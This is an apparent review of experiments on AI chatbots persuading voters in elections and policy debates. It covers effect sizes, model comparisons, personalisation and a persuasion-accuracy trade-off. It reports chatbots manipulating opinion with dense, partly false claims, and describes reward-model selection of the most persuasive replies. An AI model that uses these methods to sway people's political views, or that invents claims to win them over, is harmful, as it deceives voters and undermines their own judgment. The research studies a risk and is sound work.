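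It is unclear why Canadians and Poles moved so much further than Americans. One explanation is that Americans already knew a great deal about Trump and Harris, which would fit Broockman and Kalla's finding that information persuades more when voters know less about a candidate. But the experiments also took place at different times and in different countries, and used different AI models. The effects were probably larger in the hypothetical Polish runoff because supporters of the other first-round candidates had to choose between two people they had not planned to vote for, so their preferences were weak and easy to change.

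#### Chatbots without facts

When Lin and colleagues instructed some chatbots in Canada and Poland to avoid facts and evidence, the gap in candidate preference fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation, which they tried only in Poland, made no clear difference. In Canada, chatbots built on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models had statistically indistinguishable effects, although each group was too small to rule out moderate differences.

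In the American experiment, the regression results imply a gap of about 3.8 points when the chatbots discussed policy and 2.0 points when they discussed personality, assuming the two groups were about the same size.

#### Saying one will vote

A campaign can also gain by getting its own supporters to the polls. Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100%. Trump supporters who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot gave answers 2.2 points higher than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one. Among Harris supporters, those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot gave answers 2.1 points higher. Talking to the opponent's chatbot did not noticeably discourage people from voting.

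These averages are small partly because many people had said beforehand that they were 100% certain to vote, so they could not become more certain. Among less certain people, the gap was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

Results from the other two countries provide little support for this finding. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant effect on how likely either candidate's supporters said they were to vote. In Poland, Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to say they would vote, but Karol Nawrocki's did not. Less certain Canadian voters did give answers more than 5 points higher after the conversation than before it. That rise could have occurred without the chatbots, because people who give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a more typical one the second time. Only a comparison between randomly assigned groups rules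 out this explanation, and in Canada that comparison showed no significant effect.

### A ballot measure

The largest effects came from Massachusetts, where voters were deciding in November 2024 whether to legalise certain psychedelic drugs. Lin and colleagues recruited about 500 people and used a different design, with a control group for those who already felt strongly. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive, on a scale from 0 to 100, than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who heard the case against it ended up 5.6 points less supportive than their control group. Everyone else talked to a chatbot arguing either for or against the measure, and those two groups finished 22.7 points apart.

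The samples were small (only 99 strong opponents), so the true effect among opponents could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Even 6 points is more than the gap in candidate preference in the presidential race. As in Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, voters were easier to move on a ballot measure than in a general election.

The conversations also affected some related opinions. In the middle group, views on legalising drugs in general ended up 8.9 points apart, but views on cannabis barely differed. Cannabis has been a familiar political subject for years, while most people had probably never had a reason to form an opinion on psychedelics.

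### Less accurate chatbots on the right

Lin and colleagues fact-checked thousands of the chatbots' statements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that most statements were accurate, but that chatbots backing right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those backing left-leaning ones. The difference appeared in all three countries and across different models, although every chatbot was instructed to stick to the truth.

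Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots reproduce imbalances in what the models "know". A model's training text may contain more accurate material for one side than for the other, and the model may invent claims when told to argue for the side with less. Alternatively, the candidates' own claims may have differed in accuracy, and the chatbots may have repeated them. The errors did not obviously make the chatbots less effective. The pro-Trump chatbot moved voters who opposed its candidate further than the pro-Harris one did, but the two talked to different kinds of voters, so the comparison is not a clean test of whether accuracy helps.

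### Seven models and a campaign advertisement

These experiments cannot show whether AI persuades better than existing campaign methods, because no human argued with voters in them. That comparison requires testing advertisements and chatbots on the same kind of participants in the same survey. Chen, Kalla and Le did this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 participants in two experiments.

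In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which an advocate argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state tuition. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot that took the same position, and a third group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points. The chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points, about 50% more. All four models had a larger effect than the video, ranging from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.

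A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, was planned, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le instead used an estimate from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, in which chatbots had only matched advertisements. In that study, an advertisement against the increase shifted opinion by 9.7 pp, or an estimated 5.9 pp after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots shifted opinion by 13.6 pp. They therefore outperformed the advertisement, as they did on immigration, but the size of their lead depends heavily on the adjustment, so the tuition result is more reliable.

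The 20.3 pp figure doesn't measure how many votes a chatbot could win. In-state tuition is a narrow policy that many people have seldom thought about. The researchers also counted neutral answers as non-support, so a person who moved from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted as a convert. The video also moved opinion several times as much as candidate advertisements usually do in surveys, so the ratio between the chatbots' effect and the video's is more informative than either number alone.

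Even the ratio partly reflects the time and effort participants spent, not only the quality of the arguments. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take a couple of minutes to read, and the participant had to type replies. An advertisement takes at most a minute of passive viewing. A human volunteer who got the same amount of time with voters might close some of the gap. The difference in time and effort hardly matters for estimating what a campaign would gain by switching from videos to chatbots, as long as voters are willing to have the conversation.

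#### Which models persuaded most

The second experiment, in November 2025, had no video but used newer models and had them argue against whatever view the participant already held. Averaged across both issues and both sides, the effects were:

| Model | Average effect | Effect on the minimum wage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 16.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 14.5 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 13.6 pp |
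| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.7 pp |

Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least in both experiments. The averages across issues have wide margins of error because every model's effect varied a lot by issue and by the side it argued. The minimum wage results are more precise, with standard errors of about 1.4 percentage points, and the gap between the most and least persuasive models on that issue is too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are too close to rank.

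All four models were much more effective when they argued for the liberal position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 pp of a policy's opponents towards supporting it, but only 11.8 pp of its supporters towards opposing it. Chen, Kalla and Le warn against concluding that AI is naturally better at liberal arguments. Different people heard the liberal and conservative cases, and those who heard the liberal one may have been easier to persuade. The result could also be specific to these two policies, or to the kind of conservative who joins an online survey panel.

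### Does AI persuade better than people?

These experiments found large effects, but the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. It averaged the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants in total, giving more weight to the more precise studies. AI was ahead by 0.02 SD (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). For an evenly divided yes-or-no question, that would be a lead of 1 pp (about −2.4 to 4.7 pp). The chatbots' 6.8 pp lead over the video on immigration falls outside that range.

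The two findings are compatible. The meta-analysis compared AI with people, and the two can be similarly persuasive, as in Bai and colleagues' smoking-ban experiment. The average of such differences tends towards zero, however much both kinds of message change readers' views. Lin and colleagues' experiments could not have contributed to the average because they had no human persuaders.

The evidence was also old when it was published. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model in their data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the twelve comparisons from the seven studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven of the comparisons, participants read one fixed message, so the AI could not respond to them.

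The twelve comparisons covered vaccination, propaganda and a quiz as well as politics. Two of them relied on readers' judgments of how effective a message was, which are a poor guide to whether it changes minds. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. An average of 0.02 SD can therefore hide settings where AI does clearly better and others where it does worse.

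Hölbling and colleagues tested whether AI's persuasiveness relative to humans depended on the AI model, the subject or the format. None of the three made a significant difference when tested alone. When they put all three into one statistical model, AI did about half a standard deviation worse, relative to humans, with fixed messages than in conversations. But that statistical model estimated six numbers from twelve data points, and they warn that it may be fitting noise.

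#### Debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) was a much stronger test. It had people and AI systems compete to change British participants' minds about policy in live text chats. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

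The human persuaders included 132 randomly recruited members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. The tournament performers, debaters and canvassers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

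| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the most persuasive of the 275 members of the public and debaters had a smaller estimated effect than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on which group the human came from.

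When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 and took a minute and a half. This result does the most to explain the earlier studies, because it shows that the same technology can tie with skilled humans or beat them depending on how much it is allowed to write.

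This fits the older results reasonably well. In the early studies, GPT-3's messages were under 200 words, and it roughly tied with human writers. In 2025, the chatbots that matched advertisements wrote about 260 words in a typical conversation, and those that beat an advertisement later that year wrote 614. The models were also improving over this period, so comparing these studies can't separate the effect of length from that of ability. The debating experiment is better evidence, because the restricted AI differed only in the length and speed of its replies.

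It also helps explain what Argyle and colleagues found. Their dialogues did not beat a generic message, and the restricted AI kept none of its lead over the debaters. Both results suggest that the advantage did not come from the back-and-forth itself. A text conversation with an AI may be persuasive largely because it gets people to read a long, well-informed case that they would not otherwise have read.

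### How much the size of the effect varies

By late 2026, many experiments had confirmed that talking with an openly persuasive AI changes people's opinions more than most campaign material does. The size of the difference depends on the subject, the participants and what they know about AI.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ended a longer study with one such conversation. They had recruited registered voters by email in California, Florida and South Dakota, and the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Attitudes moved by 0.36 SD relative to a control group, and support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 21 pp in the chatbot's direction. The same researchers found larger effects in a separate experiment on this topic with people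 from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Those effects were 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the gap is a reason for caution, because much of what is known about AI persuasion comes from studies on Prolific.

Continually updated reviews of this research are only starting to appear. One is the AI Trials Observatory, which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg launched in November 2026 to review randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Velez and colleagues report that its estimate of the average effect of AI conversations on belief in conspiracy theories is 0.45 SD across nine trials. That is close to the result for universal basic income, but persuading someone that the moon landing was real differs from winning their vote because the facts about the moon landing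 are all on one side.

A short warning can considerably reduce how far a chatbot moves people's views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) pools all of the team's experiments on short warnings designed to improve people's understanding of AI. Participants moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's position without a warning, and 48% less with one (confidence interval 37% to 59%). The warnings did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, so they seem to have made people more careful about the particular conversation without putting them off the technology. Participants in most persuasion experiments get no such warning, though Lin and colleagues' participants knew that the chatbot had a goal.

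Some of the movement measured minutes after a conversation in these studies probably comes from participants politely telling researchers what they seem to want to hear. But politeness doesn't easily explain why the restricted AI did so much worse than the unrestricted one, since both groups of participants could guess equally well what the experiment was about. It also doesn't easily explain why Hackenburg and colleagues could still detect a small part of the effect months later.

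People now use stronger models than any tested in these experiments. The newest models that Lin and colleagues tested were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Chen, Kalla and Le tested models available up to November 2025, and Hackenburg and colleagues tested models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The newer models may well be more persuasive, given that chatbots went from matching advertisements to beating them within about a year, but persuasiveness does not always increase with general ability. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of 50.7% on a very difficult test of expert knowledge, about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored a few months earlier. Grok 4 was nonetheless the least persuasive model that Chen, Kalla and Le tested.

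## What makes AI-generated arguments persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three survey experiments that Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues ran with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025 to find out why some chatbots persuade better than others. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statements again. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the average persuasive conversation moved their ratings 9.4 points.

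The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its strategy and the information it had about the participant. Some participants read a short message instead of having a conversation.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Replies chosen by a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
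| Replies chosen by a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to argue with facts, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

### Conversation or a single message

Conversations were more persuasive than messages, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. The messages must therefore have moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10.

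Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but the gap between this result and the 41% to 52% advantage is smaller than it looks. Their messages moved people by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points, so an advantage of that size would be 1 to 2 points. Their experiments could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) also compared a single message with a full conversation among Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The message answered each person's own reasons for the belief and had about 79% of the conversation's effect (95% interval 58% to 101%). At least on that subject, most of the effect did not require back-and-forth.

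### Model size

Developers make models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. In the *Levers* experiments, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). The gain was 1.8 points among models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had all post-trained in the same way. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own undisclosed methods, more computation made no reliable difference.

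Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, although outside estimates put both at the same size. The overall trend predicts a smaller gain, 3.2 points, from a hundredfold increase in computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. OpenAI has not said what it changed, so the comparison cannot show which part of post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive or whether OpenAI intended that effect.

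### How a reward model chooses replies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. They used 56,283 earlier conversations, with known changes in participants' opinions, to train a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted how far a participant's opinion would move based on the conversation so far. At every turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies, the reward model scored how persuasive each would be, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

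Suppose a participant objects that a higher minimum wage would cost jobs. One draft reply cites a study of employment and another describes a struggling family. If the reward model predicts that the participant's agreement will be 58 after the first and 55 after the second, the chatbot sends the first. The extra training changes only the reward model, so the chatbot's own parameters stay the same.

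Using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Commercial models gained little from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

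A company's safeguards offer limited protection, since a campaign or a foreign government could start from an open model instead. It would be harder for them to collect tens of thousands of conversations and measure how much each one changed someone's opinion. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, does not let them share such transcripts, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

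### Information density

Each chatbot followed one of eight strategies. Arguing with facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that offered no advice on how to persuade. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing ties an issue to the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader draws out a person's views at length before making a case.

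Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute much of this pattern to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims an AI makes in a conversation, such as "unemployment fell last year." They used GPT-4o to count the claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

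Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, by an average of 0.30 points for each additional claim (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). Information density accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion across everything the researchers varied, and for 75% among the commercial models.

Newer chatbots seem to make more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt as the earlier experiments and 60 of the same issues. Its chatbot made 2.0 claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the earlier experiments. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the comparison was not controlled.

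### Do the facts do the persuading?

The researchers assigned strategies at random, but not the number of claims, so the figure of 0.30 does not mean that adding one fact to a conversation would move a voter by 0.30 points. Instructions to use evidence can also make a chatbot's replies longer, more direct and more confident, and any of these changes might persuade people. Readers might also take a long list of points as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

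The number of claims cannot fully explain the reward model's effect on persuasion. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models and increased their persuasive effect by 2.3 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the added claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of that increase. The rest presumably came from which claims the models made or how they presented them.

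The debating experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues provides stronger evidence that claims matter. Limiting the AI to the length and speed of human messages cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The loss was 0.17 points per claim removed, which suggests that each extra claim adds less once there are many. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and predicted it better than the number of words. However, the limits reduced both words and claims, so this experiment could not isolate the effect of claims either.

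When Costello and colleagues had an AI talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after a normal conversation, but by only 3.8 points when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Lin and colleagues' election chatbots were also much less persuasive when they had to avoid facts. Chen, Kalla and Le object that banning facts may make a model worse at arguing in general. This objection is even stronger for the conspiracy experiment, where the AI couldn't use reasoned argument either.

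Another group in that experiment talked to an AI that kept its replies short. It wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, yet belief still fell by 13.8 points. If each claim added 0.30 points to the effect, the shorter replies should have been about 2.6 points less effective. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points less effective to 6.9 points more effective, which excludes a 2.6-point loss. On conspiracy theories, evidence seems essential, but the amount of it seems much less important. Election arguments may differ, because there is often good evidence on both sides and no single fact that settles the matter.

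#### When asking for facts backfires

Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the same fact-based instructions that had worked best in the *Levers* experiments. Averaged across all the models, the instructions made no difference, but results for individual models varied:

| Model | Effect with a basic prompt | Effect with fact-based instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
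| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be chance, but the drop for GPT-4.1 is not. GPT-5's drop is larger but less certain, because the model's effect varied a lot with the issue and the side it argued.

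Chen, Kalla and Le had an AI rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged the participant to do something concrete, such as signing a petition, but not in those with more named sources and numbers. GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the basic prompt. However, the researchers did not assign the techniques at random, and a chatbot may have been more likely to suggest a petition once someone already seemed to agree. The ratings also don't measure information density, since a reply can contain a dozen factual claims without naming a source.

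The two studies may conflict because newer models already use plenty of facts. In November 2025 the chatbots wrote 757 words in a typical conversation, and asking such a model for still more evidence may crowd out other things that work. This explanation is speculative, and the safer conclusion is that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so. We also cannot infer from these results what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most.

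### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked whether the factual claims made by persuasive chatbots were true. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. By that standard, 81% were accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the AI's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. All of those messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the AI rated other models' claims accurately.

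The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive version from August 2024. Adding the reward model to open models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

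The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the chatbot's model, training, prompt and access to personal information. These moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. The chatbots made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one.

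False claims do not appear to explain why the arguments were persuasive. For a given total number of claims, experimental conditions with more false ones were not significantly more persuasive. The researchers also told one large open model to make up its evidence. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary fact-based instructions, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

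False claims don't seem to be less persuasive than true ones. In the debating experiment, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same relationship with persuasion. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also very bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied, and people felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones.

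The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy may arise because a model that has to produce 20 or 30 claims in a few minutes may run out of points it can support and start inventing them. If readers cannot tell the difference, the invented claims will persuade them as well as the supported ones. A reward model trained only on changes of opinion would not score a claim higher for being true.

The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is not inevitable. Training open models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them noticeably less persuasive. In the debating experiment, some AI models were more accurate than the humans, while others were far less accurate. A developer that rewarded both accuracy and persuasion might get both, but a campaign that cared only about votes would have little reason to try unless journalists or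 opponents were likely to catch its mistakes.

### Personalisation and microtargeting

Political microtargeting means sending different messages to different people based on data about them. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American election. Writing a separate message for each voter used to be impractical, and many people feared that AI would make it practical.

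In the *Levers* experiments, personalisation added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried telling the chatbot the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that included personal details such as age, education, ideology and party, and giving such details to the reward model. None of the three methods added more than 1 point. But all the chatbots could read and respond to what participants typed, so the experiments measured the effect of adding information about participants to conversations that were already somewhat personal.

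Earlier findings on whether personalisation helps are mixed. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a large advantage from personalisation in debates. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found none, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) concluded that matching advertisements to people's personalities works.

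| Study | Information about the person | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six facts, such as age and political affiliation | Opinion before and after a 10-minute debate | Personalised GPT-4 beat human debaters; ordinary GPT-4 roughly tied with them |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics and political views | Opinion before and after one message | Personalised and generic messages about equally persuasive |
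| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Opinion after one message | 4.8 pp personalised, 6.2 pp generic; not a significant difference |
| Simchon and colleagues | One personality trait, openness to experience | How persuasive people found advertisements | Slightly higher ratings for matching advertisements |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Simchon and colleagues relied on ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, which are a poor guide to whether it changes minds. They defend this by citing a review in which such ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. They also estimate that matching would lead an extra 2,490 people out of 100,000 to rate an advertisement above the midpoint of the scale, which they count as persuasion but which is not a measure of votes. The effect of matching was less than half as large for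 advertisements that ChatGPT had rewritten as for real ones.

How useful personalisation looks also depends on what it is compared with. Simchon and colleagues compared advertisements that suited a reader's personality with ones that suited it less. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) likewise had people choose between iPhone advertisements that ChatGPT's predecessor had written for opposite personalities. A campaign wouldn't deliberately send people the wrong advertisement, so it needs to know whether a personalised message beats a good general one. Hackenburg and Margetts tested all three kinds, and found that mismatched messages moved opinion by 3.1 pp, correctly personalised ones by 4.8 pp and generic ones by 6.2 pp. If they had compared personalised messages only with mismatched ones, personalisation would have looked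 useful, although even that gap could be due to chance.

The same caution applies to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), which tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched advertisements. The warnings did not remove the advantage of matching, but the study again compared matched messages with non-targeted ones, and it measured how persuasive the advertisements were.

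The debate results are harder to dismiss because Salvi and colleagues measured actual changes of opinion. They matched 900 Americans with a human opponent or GPT-4 and gave half of the opponents a short profile of the person they were debating. With a profile, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of leaving people in closer agreement with it. If a human had a 50% chance of bringing someone to a given level of agreement, GPT-4 would have a 64% chance. The 95% interval runs from 26% to 161% higher odds, so the true advantage could be modest or very large. The difference between GPT-4 with and without a profile was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

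The format of the debates may also have favoured personalisation. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the choice of arguments mattered more. Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the personalised and ordinary versions, and they suspect that the profile affected which arguments GPT-4 raised. A chatbot that can write 300 words per reply can include most of the good arguments. That would explain why a profile helped in short debates but added almost nothing in the *Levers* conversations, though nobody has tested it directly. Participants also had to defend a side assigned at random, unlike people in ordinary political conversations with a chatbot, and in every group except the one facing personalised GPT-4, their opinions tended to harden in favour of that side.

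Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that personalisation may fail because the best arguments for a policy appeal to most people, whatever their background. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known too little about particular groups, or stereotyped them. Giving it more facts about a person made no statistically significant difference (0.13 pp per additional fact). Teeny and Matz objected that this result did not rule out personalised persuasion by AI. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), and said they expected other methods to find some benefit.

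Most of these studies used little more information about each person than a questionnaire would collect. An assistant that has helped someone with work, health and family problems for a year could know far more about what that person cares about and whom they trust. The small gains from tailoring arguments to age, party and stated opinions are not good evidence of how persuasive such an assistant could be.

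## Which voters change their minds, and for how long

Chatbots gain little by tailoring their arguments to a voter's age or party, but the same argument can still move one voter much further than another. An average effect doesn't show these differences. Suppose a chatbot talks to 1,000 people and raises support for a policy by an average of 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone may have moved 5 points, or 100 people may have moved 50 points and the other 900 not at all.

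It matters for an election whether everyone moves a little or a few people move a lot. In the first case, only people who started within 5 points of the midpoint change sides, and they end up barely in favour. In the second, someone who started at 20 ends at 70, and the other side will have to work harder to win that person back.

No experiment can directly measure how far a conversation moved one particular person, because nobody can both have the conversation and not have it. But the spread of answers gives some evidence of whether many people moved a little or a few moved a lot. If everyone moves by 5 points in the same direction, the standard deviation stays the same. If a random tenth of people move by 50 points and nobody else moves, the variance (the standard deviation squared) rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 50² = 225. With a standard deviation of 30 in the control group, the treatment group's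 would be √(30² + 225), or about 33.5. This evidence can mislead, because the spread shrinks if most of the people who move are opponents moving towards the middle.

Each voter picks one candidate, so small shifts in opinion show up as a few people switching while most keep their choice. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* gives David Rand's figures for the election experiments. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, reported a different voting intention after the conversation. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* counts only Americans who had not planned to vote for the candidate the chatbot promoted. One in 35 of them switched to Trump, and one in 21 to Harris. Some of the people who switched would probably have changed their answer without talking to a chatbot.

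Beliefs can also change all at once. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Among people who saw no warning about the chatbot, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of those who had started at 3 or above, 34.4% abandoned the belief entirely, which means each fell by at least 3 points. These reversals alone lowered that group's average by about 1 point.

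An average effect of zero can result from opposite effects on different groups. In an $8.9 million experiment with 2 million American voters, eight months of social media advertising against Trump had no detectable effect on average turnout (Aggarwal et al., 2023). Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the fall could have been due to chance.

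### Opponents have more room to move

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved an average of 15.2 points toward its position, compared with 9.4 points for all participants. The simplest explanation is that people who disagree have more room to move. Suppose a conversation moves everyone a tenth of the way to complete agreement, which is 100 on the scale. Someone who starts at 10 moves 9 points, someone at 50 moves 5, and someone at 90 moves 1, even if all three find the arguments equally good.

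How far voters move depends on more than how much room they have on the scale. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs, strong opponents and strong supporters could both move across almost the whole scale, yet opponents moved more than twice as far. The opponents also moved at least as far as people without extreme views, who shifted by roughly 11 points in each direction if both sides were equally effective. Perhaps the opponents' views came from a general unease about drugs, while strong supporters had already looked into the subject, but the samples were too small to say much more.

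Accounts of the American presidential experiment disagree on which side's voters were easier to move. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.51 points towards Trump. Science News reported the larger shift among Harris voters. The regression results from Lin and colleagues fit AIhub's version better. They imply that, among people who had leaned towards Trump, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and those who talked to the pro-Trump one ended up about 3.7 points apart, compared with 2.1 points among people who had leaned towards Harris.

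A weak argument may put off people who already agree with it. When the pro-Nawrocki chatbot in Poland had to avoid facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Lin and colleagues attribute the shift to the chatbot, but some of it could be the usual drift away from extreme answers when people are asked again.

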